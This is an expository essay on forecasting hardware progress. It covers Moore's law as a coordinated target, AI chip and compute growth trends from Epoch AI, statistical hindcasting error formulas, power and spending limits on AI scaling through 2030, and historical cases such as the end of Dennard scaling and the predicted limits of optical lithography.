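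Chipmakers could afford the growth because their market was expanding. Spencer and Seidel put the industry's growth at over 15% a year for several decades, with sales expected to exceed $135 billion in 1995. Cheaper transistors created new uses, and revenue from those uses paid for the research behind the next generation. But companies could have taken the extra revenue as profit, so explaining why so many spent it on keeping to the same schedule also requires looking at competition and the target itself.

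### Would the trend have occurred anyway?

*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) traces how the law became a self-fulfilling prophecy. Wally Rhines, a longtime head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, argued instead that the law is a special case of the learning curve (Wright's law) and would have held however the industry cut the cost of a switch (quoted in Bits&Chips). While total production grows exponentially, both views predict the same exponential trend. The learning curve may also depend on belief, since companies build factories partly because they expect costs to fall and sales to rise.

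The ideal test would compare two groups of companies with the same technology but different targets. No such case exists, but the history of chips offers some weaker tests.

Shared belief in Moore's law cannot have started the trend, though it may have affected the later rate. Moore's five data points describe progress that engineers made before he had published any forecast, and that progress was faster than what came later.

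A better test comes from the 1990s, when the industry changed its target. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, recounts that in 1992 SEMATECH set out to shorten the interval between generations from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still assumed three years, but the next generation arrived a year early. The 1997 roadmap then adopted two years, and chipmakers kept to that interval for several generations. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by about 62% a year from 1995 to 1999.

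This suggests that the old three-year rhythm was at least partly a convention. However, Flamm also mentions growing global competition, which gave companies another reason to hurry. His price data support this. Prices of power transistors, which were outside the mainstream technology that the roadmap covered, went from falling less than 1% a year to falling about 10%. Something other than the roadmap was therefore pushing prices down across the industry, although the price declines for microprocessors and memory accelerated much more. Flamm was not a neutral observer, since he had helped devise the US policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies.

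After the industry settled into a two-year rhythm, some people in it repeatedly asked to slow down because research and new factories had become so expensive. No company did, since each expected its rivals to keep up the pace. This is stronger evidence for MacKenzie's mechanism than the speed-up is, because expectations about competitors sustained a rate that companies had a financial reason to abandon.

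Expecting Moore's law to hold was not enough to keep Intel on schedule in the 2010s, though probably few companies were more committed to that schedule. Intel had planned to follow its 14-nanometer chips of 2014 with a 10-nanometer generation about two years later, but it did not ship 10-nanometer chips in volume until 2019. The delay did not mean that the whole industry had reached a physical limit, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others, had comparable chips in production in 2018.

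The international roadmap ended in 2016. According to *Looking to the Future*, a more general roadmap for devices and systems was to replace it. Intel's schedule had already slipped by then, and leading manufacturers have kept releasing new generations since. The end of the roadmap therefore looks more like a consequence of the slowdown than its cause. By 2016 only a few companies could afford to make the most advanced chips, and they probably needed a public document less to coordinate with their suppliers.

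The evidence best fits an account in which physics allowed a long run of improvements, growing sales paid for the rising effort, and coordination and rivalry kept companies close to the same schedule and affected whether a generation took two years or three. It is still unknown how much slower or more erratic progress would have been without a shared target.

### Transistor scaling in 2025 and 2026

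Chipmakers are still shrinking transistors, but more slowly. *State of Moore's Law 2025* (2025) reports that TSMC began mass production of its 2-nanometer generation in late 2025. Compared with the 3-nanometer generation, the new chips run 10% to 15% faster or use 25% to 30% less power. Samsung also started 2-nanometer production that year. Both companies use a new kind of transistor in which the gate, the part that switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on all sides. In the previous design, the FinFET, the gate covered three sides of a thin fin. Intel describes the same change for its 18A generation in *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* and expects the next decade of improvement to depend on making these transistors smaller.

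Names such as "2 nanometers" no longer refer to any dimension of the chip. In figures from imec, a Belgian research center that works with most of the leading chip companies, neighboring gates in this generation are 48 nanometers apart. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* explains how to get density from such numbers. Designers build chips out of standard cells, and the area of a cell depends on the gate spacing and the cell's height. Between the 2-nanometer generation and one called A3, imec expects the spacing to fall from 48 to 39 nanometers and the height from about 132 to 50. The same area would then hold

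$$\frac{48 \times 132}{39 \times 50} \approx 3.2$$

times as many cells. Tom's Hardware gives the date for that generation as 2038. A 3.2-fold increase in about 12 years amounts to one doubling roughly every seven years, compared with every two years for most of the history of Moore's law. (Chipmakers can also stack whole chips on top of each other, which the calculation leaves out.)

Most of the expected gain comes from reducing the height of the cells. On imec's roadmap, the gates stop getting closer together in 2030. Later generations would place one transistor on top of another, so a pair takes up about the area of one. This resembles what Moore found in 1975, when one source of density gains was running out and the others had to sustain the trend.

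### Why AI chips improve faster than their transistors

Makers of AI chips can also get more arithmetic out of a given number of transistors in other ways, for example by using shorter numbers. Multiplying two numbers of $b$ binary digits takes about $b^2$ elementary steps, as in long multiplication by hand, so a circuit for short numbers is much smaller. Short numbers also take less memory. AI models tolerate the loss of precision unusually well, and engineers have moved much of the work from 32 bits per number to 16, 8 and in some cases 4. On Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. But these gains are limited, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and only two more are left before each number is a single bit.

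Another way is to build circuits for one job. A general-purpose processor uses much of its area and energy to fetch and schedule instructions. AI models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, so designers can build units that perform hundreds of multiplications for each instruction. Much of this saving also comes only once, when designers first replace a general circuit with a specialized one.

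Fast arithmetic is useless if the chip has to wait for data. The speed that a program reaches is at most

$$\min(\text{peak arithmetic speed},\ \text{memory bandwidth} \times \text{operations per byte})$$

A chip that can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second but read only 3 trillion bytes a second must perform more than 300 operations for each byte it reads to stay busy. Generating text with a language model often requires far fewer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token. For such work, faster memory helps more than extra transistors.

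Manufacturers provide that memory through packaging, placing stacks of memory chips beside the processor and connecting them with thousands of short wires. They can also join several processors into a unit larger than a lithography machine could print in one piece. Wccftech notes that packaging has made it less urgent for companies to move to each new generation of transistors. Moore had already written in 1965 that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller parts in separate packages.

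The total speed of AI chips, like training compute, is the product of several trends. A forecaster has to separate these trends, as Moore did, to see which are close to their limits.

### Have yearly product plans replaced the roadmap?

The old roadmap has a successor from IEEE, an engineering association. The *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) covers logic and memory chips 15 years ahead, along with packaging for AI, and IEEE issued an update in 2025. But data center builders pay more attention to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In 2024 Nvidia said it would release a new generation every year instead of every two, and in March 2025 it published its plans through 2028.

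These plans do part of what the roadmap did. Memory makers, packaging companies and builders of data centers need to know years in advance how much memory, power and cooling the next chips will require. If they all prepare for a chip due in 2027, Nvidia will have the parts to make it and customers ready to install it. A delay would cost all of them money, which makes the plan partly self-fulfilling in the way MacKenzie described.

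But Nvidia writes its plan alone and can change it, whereas hundreds of people from competing companies had to agree on the roadmap. The plan is also partly advertising, as Moore's law was for Intel in Lécuyer's account. Manufacturers take more than a year to develop a new generation of transistors, so some yearly products have to improve through packaging, memory or numbers with fewer bits. Nvidia's 2025 plan covered about three years. To plan for the 2030s, toolmakers still depend on imec, IEEE and their own agreements with the few companies that buy the most advanced machines.

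## How far ahead can hardware trends be extrapolated?

The chip industry's roadmaps set out what engineers intended to build. A forecaster can also ignore the engineering and extend the trend in past data. Researchers can test this method by hindcasting, which means picking a past year, forecasting the years after it from only the earlier data, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Once they have done this enough times, they know how large the errors usually are and can attach a margin of error to a new forecast.

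### Moore's law and Wright's law as forecasting rules

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran this test on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminum and beer. They had 10 to 39 years of data on each technology's production and inflation-adjusted unit cost, and compared six formulas for predicting that cost. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while in Wright's law it depends on total production so far. Goddard's rule uses only the current year's production, which would make sense if costs fell purely because of economies of scale. The other three were a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay and two combinations of simpler rules.

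Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's formula, which combines the two laws, matched past data well but made such erratic forecasts that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A formula with more constants to adjust can fit random variation in the data as well as the trend. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

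Moore's law and Wright's law perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. An exponentially growing market turns Wright's law into Moore's law, and the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the calculation also works in reverse. Suppose that cost falls as $p = p_0 e^{-at}$ and total production grows as $X = X_0 e^{gt}$. Solving the second equation for time gives $t = \ln(X/X_0)/g$, and putting this into the first gives

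$$p = p_0 \left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-a/g}$$

If a technology's cost falls exponentially at rate $a$ while its cumulative production grows exponentially at rate $g$, then cost falls as a power of cumulative production, with exponent $a/g$. This is Wright's law, even though the calculation does not assume that production caused the cost to fall. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every technology, and that the exponents they measured for Wright's law matched $a/g$ closely. They therefore could not tell from their data whether costs fall because people make more of a product or because knowledge accumulates over time for other reasons.

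A forecaster gains little by checking Wright's law against Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues later tested both in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and found that their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. The choice between them matters when production growth changes. If sales suddenly speed up, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of this to tell which is right.

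### Why the error grows with the horizon

The same study used data through 2009 to forecast the price of electricity from home solar systems. Its central forecast for 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The typical error grew from a factor of two in the 2020 forecast to about five in the 2030 forecast.

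Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth. They began by changing the usual picture of a trend. Forecasters often draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and treat the scatter around it as noise. On that view, a bad year has no lasting effect, because the next point is expected to land near the line again. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

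$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost, $\mu$ is the average yearly change (the drift), and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the model's forecasts for all later years also go up by 20%.

To forecast, one averages the last $m$ yearly changes and assumes that the average will continue for $\tau$ more years. Two things can go wrong. New shocks will arrive, and since they are independent, their variances add up to $\sigma^2\tau$. The estimated drift will also be slightly off. An average of $m$ changes has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, and using it for $\tau$ years multiplies the error by $\tau$ and its variance by $\tau^2$. Together these give

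$$\text{error variance} = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Most of the forecast error comes from new shocks if the forecast covers fewer years than the historical data, and from uncertainty about the true rate of improvement if it covers more.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only six years of data, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The likely reason is that shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually slow progress tends to precede another. They allowed for this by letting a fraction $\theta$ of each year's shock carry over into the next, which changes the formula to

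$$\text{error variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[\left((1+\theta)^2 - \frac{2\theta}{m}\right)\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right) - 2\theta\right]$$

With $\theta = 0.63$ it matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. If $\theta$ is zero, it reduces to the simple version.

Some of the trends in the data had broken, and Farmer and Lafond kept the resulting errors, so the margin already allows for breaks as large and frequent as those in the data. Their forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 years they could test properly, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable.

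The method may do somewhat worse in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting in the 1960s would not have known to leave nuclear power out. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although Farmer and Lafond had little data that far ahead. Expert judgment is not obviously safer, since forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

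### An illustrative forecast

Suppose that a chip's performance per dollar has grown by about 35% a year (0.30 in natural logarithms), with $\sigma = 0.20$, and that 15 years of data are available. These numbers are hypothetical but not extreme. Farmer and Lafond estimated a yearly log change of −0.50 and a $\sigma$ of 0.24 for the cost of a transistor.

The central forecast for ten years ahead is $e^{0.30 \times 10}$, or about a 20-fold improvement. The error variance is

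$$0.20^2 \times \left(10 + \frac{10^2}{15}\right) \approx 0.67$$

so the standard deviation is 0.82. Since $e^{0.82}$ is about 2.3, one standard deviation runs from 20 divided by 2.3 to 20 times 2.3. The table shows how the range changes with the assumptions.

| Illustrative case | Central forecast | Range of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years ahead | 20-fold | 9-fold to 45-fold |
| 3 years ahead | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold to 3.6-fold |
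| 10 years ahead, $\sigma$ doubled to 0.40 | 20-fold | 4-fold to 103-fold |
| 10 years ahead, correlated shocks ($\theta = 0.63$) | 20-fold | 7-fold to 60-fold |

About a third of outcomes should fall outside these ranges. The forecast is precise enough at three years to plan a data center, but at ten years it mostly shows that chips will be much better. The uncertainty looks smaller when expressed in time. At this growth rate, an error of 0.82 corresponds to 2.7 years, so the 20-fold improvement would probably arrive between 7 and 13 years from now.

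### How fast AI hardware is growing

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates for AI. These rates come from a dashboard that it updated on November 5, 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years | since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | since 2024 |
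| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | 5.2 months | since 2020 |

The price-performance figure is the closest to what Farmer and Lafond tested, because it is the inverse of a unit cost. Epoch AI calculated it from the chips that customers bought in each of 12 quarters, through the end of 2025. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes at that speed, so it leaves out most of the gain from switching to shorter numbers. Price-performance rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

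Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% for the yearly rate of improvement, which compounds to between 4.7-fold and 12.6-fold over five years. But this interval describes how well a trend line fits the past three years, and a forecast also has to allow for new shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile, and their relationship implies a $\sigma$ of roughly 0.3 for a technology improving 49% a year. With three years of data, the central forecast is a 7.3-fold improvement from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, with a one-standard-deviation range of 2.5-fold to 22-fold, already wider than Epoch AI's 90% interval.

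A longer record would narrow the range. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's 2025 GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100. This also comes to about 49% a year over nine years, and with $m = 9$ the range for 2030 shrinks to between 3-fold and 17-fold. The comparison uses only two chips, but the estimated drift in the random-walk model depends only on the first and last values.

AI chips offer an early test of Wright's law against Moore's, since production growth has changed. The computing power of chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023, while price-performance barely moved. Price-performance surged after sales growth slowed, the opposite of what Wright's law would have predicted. This is weak evidence, because the period covers only one major change of chip generation, and Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin that depends on how scarce its chips are.

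Total capacity is harder to measure. Epoch AI counts it in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Its *AI Chip Sales* warns that these speeds come from specification sheets and that some of the chips sold are not yet running. For most chips, the 90% interval for the number sold spans about a factor of two. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but its *Data Insights* of November 2026 reports more recent growth of 2.6-fold in a year. Over the same year, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that also counts memory and the connections between chips, so whether growth in capacity has slowed depends partly on what the capacity is used for. Epoch AI also sees hints that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's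 next generation of chips.

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. The most recent part of this trend is the least certain because Epoch AI has had limited data on closed models since early 2025.

It would be a mistake to apply the error formula to capacity or training compute as if they were ordinary technologies, mainly because neither is a unit cost. Both can grow just because companies spend more, and nobody has tested the formula on budget growth. Both are also growing faster than the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of 2.3 a year.

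### Better chips or bigger budgets

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the improvement in chips gives

$$3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2$$

which is close to the measured growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth comes from spending and one quarter from better chips. The periods do not match exactly, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 2.5-fold yearly growth in costs would put the share of spending nearer 60%. On either figure, spending has mattered more.

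Growth from spending can stop sooner than growth from better chips. Engineers still know how to make chips after investors lose interest, and the next generation is usually well into development by the time the current one is on sale. But a training budget has to grow by a larger amount each year to keep the same percentage rate, and executives can freeze it within a quarter. If training budgets had stopped growing at the end of 2025, training compute would be on course to grow about 7-fold by 2030 instead of about 3,000-fold.

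Leading developers have also grown by using a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centers went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world in 2025. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute. If their combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

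A similar ceiling applies to individual training runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that a leading run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity. If training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year and capacity 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year, and a single run would need all the AI chips in the world in a little over five years. Developers could train for longer, but they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so growth in training compute would have to slow well before then.

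A pause in spending growth would slow the growth of total capacity only gradually. Suppose the capacity added each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, and companies then hold their spending constant while chips keep improving by 49% a year. Installed capacity would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, as long as few old chips were retired. The change would therefore be noticeable later in total capacity than in budgets.

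### What could slow the growth before 2030

The statistical method assumes that the process behind the trend will stay much the same. For AI hardware, one can check this directly because the trend's physical requirements are known. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) concluded that training runs of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would probably be possible by 2030. It found that electric power would likely be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. A year later, *AI in 2030* extrapolated to about $10^{29}$ operations, or 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, and found no single obstacle that clearly ruled this out.

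Newer chips do more work per watt, so power needs grow more slowly than compute, but still quickly. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The largest AI data centers of late 2026 are approaching one gigawatt. Construction has so far kept up with the trend. Builders can finish a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, so no one place has to supply all the power.

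The global outlook is less favorable. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that, under governments' stated policies, data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double the 485 terawatt-hours of 2025 (summarized in Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or about 390 terawatt-hours, equivalent to a continuous load of 44 gigawatts.

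The agency's projection can be turned into a rough forecast of compute. Epoch AI put American AI data centers at about 5 gigawatts and assumed that they made up half of the world's total. If AI drew around 10 gigawatts in 2025, the projection implies that its electricity use will grow about 40% a year. OpenAI's figures suggest that computing power per watt improves by about a third each year. Together, these rates would increase AI compute 1.9-fold a year, compared with the recent 2.5-fold. Over five years, that is about 23-fold rather than 98-fold. Both inputs are uncertain, and chips' efficiency could improve faster. If it doesn't, the agency's projection leaves too little electricity for the present trend to continue to 2030.

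Delays in connecting to the grid are one reason the agency expects slower growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and not all of them will be built. The agency also pointed to shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, and whichever of these is scarcest limits growth.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that chip supply is tight but can still grow in bursts. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter than in the second, and the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Demand grew faster than supply for part of the year. By May, renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, so renters got less computing power per dollar, even if chips had become better value to buy.

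Export rules affect who can use AI chips more than how many the world makes, so a forecast for one country can fail while the global trend continues. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by renting chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times.

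Money may run short before the physical inputs do. Epoch AI estimated that spending on AI chips and data centers would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output, and that it already took up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. These companies' capital spending had been growing by about 70% a year, which, with chips improving by 49% a year, is enough to explain the 2.5-fold yearly growth in new capacity. Those rates would not sustain the leading developers' fourfold yearly growth once they could no longer take share from other companies.

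*AI in 2030* concluded that companies' spending plans were consistent with continued scaling until 2028, which gives forecasters fairly concrete grounds for extending the compute trend that far. After that, the required spending becomes hard to believe. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027, quadrupling new capacity each year with chips that improve by 49% a year would take $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is well over a tenth of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI were already accelerating the economy dramatically. Its researchers do not rule this out, and they list the automation of AI research among the most credible reasons for the trend to change before 2030.

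## When do the expectations of a paradigm break down?

Forecasters who extend a hardware trend assume that engineers can keep improving chips much as they have so far. Edward Constant, the historian of the turbojet, distinguished two ways this assumption can fail. In a functional failure, the technology no longer does its job under the conditions its users now need. In a presumptive anomaly, it still works well, but science implies that it will fail later or that a radically different system would do much better. De Liso and colleagues note that a new paradigm can also arise when engineers borrow a technology from a different field. For example, engineers first built steam engines to pump water out of mines and later put them into ships.

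### Functional failure: the end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, chipmakers had a method for shrinking transistors without making their chips run hotter. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues developed it at IBM and described it in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). A transistor on a chip is a switch that lets current through when there is enough voltage on its gate. The method is to divide all its dimensions and voltages by the same factor $\kappa$ and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by $\kappa$. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the smaller switch behaves like the larger one. Dennard and colleagues built transistors of both sizes with $\kappa = 5$, and the measurements nearly matched after rescaling.

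The power that a circuit uses is proportional to $CV^2f$, where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to change its voltage), $V$ is the supply voltage and $f$ is how often it switches. Shrinking the circuit divides $C$ and $V$ by $\kappa$, lets it switch $\kappa$ times as often and divides its area $A$ by $\kappa^2$. The power per unit of area is then

$$\frac{(C/\kappa)\,(V/\kappa)^2\,(\kappa f)}{A/\kappa^2} = \frac{CV^2f}{A}$$

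which is what it was before. With the usual $\kappa$ of about 1.4, each generation put twice as many transistors into the same area and ran them 1.4 times as fast on the same power. If the voltage stays where it is, however, the result is

$$\frac{(C/\kappa)\,V^2\,(\kappa f)}{A/\kappa^2} = \kappa^2\,\frac{CV^2f}{A}$$

and the power density doubles with each generation. A 100-watt chip would become a 400-watt chip in two generations, while air cooling can cope with about 130 watts.

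The supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak some current even when switched off. This leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on, increasing roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt. *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* (Hardavellas, 2012) explained that the supply voltage has to stay above the threshold for the transistor to switch reliably, so when the threshold stopped falling, the supply voltage did too. *Getting Gigascale Chips* (ACM Queue, October 2003) put leakage at close to half of a chip's total power, the point at which lowering the supply voltage further makes no sense.

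Dennard and colleagues had noticed the problem in 1974. Leakage was the one characteristic that did not scale, because it depends on temperature. Cooling the chip would have helped, but they wrote that anyone designing for room temperature had to accept it. At the voltages of the time, leakage mattered mainly for memory chips. The original paper identified the weakness that ended the recipe, but this did not help predict when the end would come.

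Growth in single-processor performance slowed sharply around 2004. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), performance, judged mainly by clock rate, had been growing about 100-fold a decade and then slowed to about 2-fold. Designers had made the problem worse by splitting each instruction into shorter steps to raise clock rates faster than Dennard's rules allowed, so chips were already getting hotter while the voltage was still coming down.

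Designers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Two cores that run at 80% of the original voltage and clock rate use $2 \times 0.8^3 \approx 1.02$ times the original power and can do up to 1.6 times as much work. But the gain depends on dividing the work between them. In 2011, the National Research Council found that programmers could use two or four cores by giving each a separate task, but had mostly failed to split a single task across cores. The multiplications in AI models are unusually easy to split this way.

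Transistor counts kept growing exponentially through all this. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would eventually have melted. That is true only if all the transistors are busy. Designers can keep adding transistors if they leave more of them idle or run them slowly, although this reduces the benefit of each new generation. A forecast of transistor counts made in 2000 would have been fairly accurate for the next decade, but a forecast of clock rates would have been about ten times too high by 2010.

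Chip designers had solved an earlier power problem. By the early 1980s, chips were using several watts because their circuits drew power all the time. Designers switched to CMOS circuits, which draw power only while their output is changing. In a busy machine that is about 1% of the time, so the switch cut power by a factor of more than 30, and computers kept improving. No such replacement was ready in 2004. The National Research Council noted that many of the candidates, like existing transistors, worked by controlling the flow of electrons over an energy barrier, and would therefore run into power limits too.

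### Presumptive anomaly: the turbojet and the superconducting computer

Aircraft with piston engines and propellers were still improving quickly when engineers began to look for an alternative. Between the mid-1920s and the mid-1940s, engine power rose from 350 to 3,500 horsepower and speeds rose from 200 to 400 miles per hour. But aerodynamics had become a mathematical science in the 1920s, and aerodynamicists started to ask what would happen near the speed of sound, which is about 770 miles per hour at sea level.

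At low speeds, engineers can treat air as though nothing could compress it. U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Transonic Flow* explains that this assumption gets worse as an airplane speeds up, so that calculations of drag, for example, become less and less accurate. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form and drag rises steeply. Propellers get there before the rest of the aircraft, because their tips move forward and around at the same time:

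$$v_{\text{tip}} = \sqrt{v_{\text{aircraft}}^2 + v_{\text{rotation}}^2}$$

If an aircraft's propeller tips circle at 560 miles per hour and the aircraft flies at 400, the tips move through the air at 688. That is faster than sound at 30,000 feet, where the cold air lowers the speed of sound to about 680.

When aerodynamicists concluded that propellers would stop working normally at higher speeds, the fastest aircraft had reached about half the speed of sound. The engineers who took this prediction seriously developed the turbojet. The prediction turned out to be right. During the Second World War, some of the fastest fighters had serious, sometimes fatal, trouble caused by air compressing around them.

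The backers of superconducting computers made the same kind of argument. Some materials lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. In 1962 Brian Josephson predicted that current could flow between two superconductors through a thin non-superconducting barrier. Two researchers at Bell Laboratories confirmed this in 1963, and IBM found that such a junction made a very fast switch and hoped to build computers up to 100 times as fast as existing ones. Given the physicists' warnings about semiconductors, IBM seemed to have both of the reasons in Constant's definition: a limit on the old system and a much better new one.

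The new system had its own difficulties. The computer needed expensive liquid helium to run. Its parts had to survive repeated temperature changes of more than 300 degrees Celsius, even though a junction's layers could expand and contract by different amounts. Engineers were also slow to settle on a material, eventually choosing niobium over lead. IBM ended the project in 1983, when silicon still had much room to improve.

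Even if IBM had reached its goal of a hundredfold advantage, it would have been only about ten years ahead of silicon, and the project lasted nineteen years. Ordinary processors became about 10,000 times as fast between 1980 and 2000, or 100 times as fast in each decade, according to the National Research Council's figures. IBM did know that silicon would improve. One of its researchers wrote in 1980 that the devices could compete with "projected semiconductor integrated circuits", but that comparison depended on the projection being accurate.

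De Liso and colleagues hesitate to call the project a failure and prefer the term "false-failed innovation". In 2013 D-Wave delivered a computer that used Josephson junctions, and the following year an American intelligence agency began a new program to develop superconducting computers. The physics was sound, but that was not enough to replace a technology that was improving so quickly.

### Why optical lithography outlived its predicted limits

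From 1977 on, experts repeatedly predicted that optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light, would soon reach its limit and be replaced by X-rays or electron beams. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) collected these predictions and interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry to find out why the predictions had been wrong.

The experts relied on a correct formula from optics. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

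$$\text{resolution} = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ is the numerical aperture, a measure of the size of the lens, and $k_1$ is a constant that depends on the lens and on the light-sensitive coating, among other things. In the late 1970s, experts put $k_1$ at 1.0 and the largest practical aperture at 0.167. They thought it would be hard to use light with a wavelength below about 0.24 microns. The limit was therefore 0.24 divided by 0.167, or 1.44 microns.

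They had a reason for ruling out larger lenses. A larger lens gives a sharper image but has less depth of focus, which is how far the silicon surface can be out of place before the image blurs:

$$\text{depth of focus} = 0.5\,\frac{\lambda}{NA^2}$$

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. With $k_1 = 1$, this gives a numerical aperture of 0.5 divided by 3, or 0.167, at any wavelength. Shorter wavelengths therefore appeared to be the only way to print smaller features.

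All of these numbers turned out to be adjustable, including, eventually, the wavelength. The existing machines focused light with mirrors, which made apertures above 0.167 very difficult. Machines with glass lenses arrived in 1978, and the Japanese optics companies Nikon and Canon then made much larger lenses than anyone in the industry had expected. Chipmakers learned to hold the silicon in place so precisely that they needed a depth of focus only about equal to the feature size. Better coatings and tighter control of production also lowered $k_1$. The table shows how these changes affected the limit, with the wavelength held at 0.24 microns.

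| Numerical aperture | $k_1$ | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.167 (forecast of the late 1970s) | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 (in production) | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 (in research) | 0.24 |

By the time Henderson was writing, experts had lowered their estimate of the limit by a factor of six, to about 0.2 microns, although the physics had not changed. They expected optical lithography to be replaced within three or four years. Chipmakers passed that limit too, partly by switching to lasers with a wavelength of 0.193 microns, shorter than the experts of the late 1970s had thought practical.

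The delay hurt the alternatives. Designers had intended the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by the early 1990s the machines had to print features close to 0.1 microns to be worth buying. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

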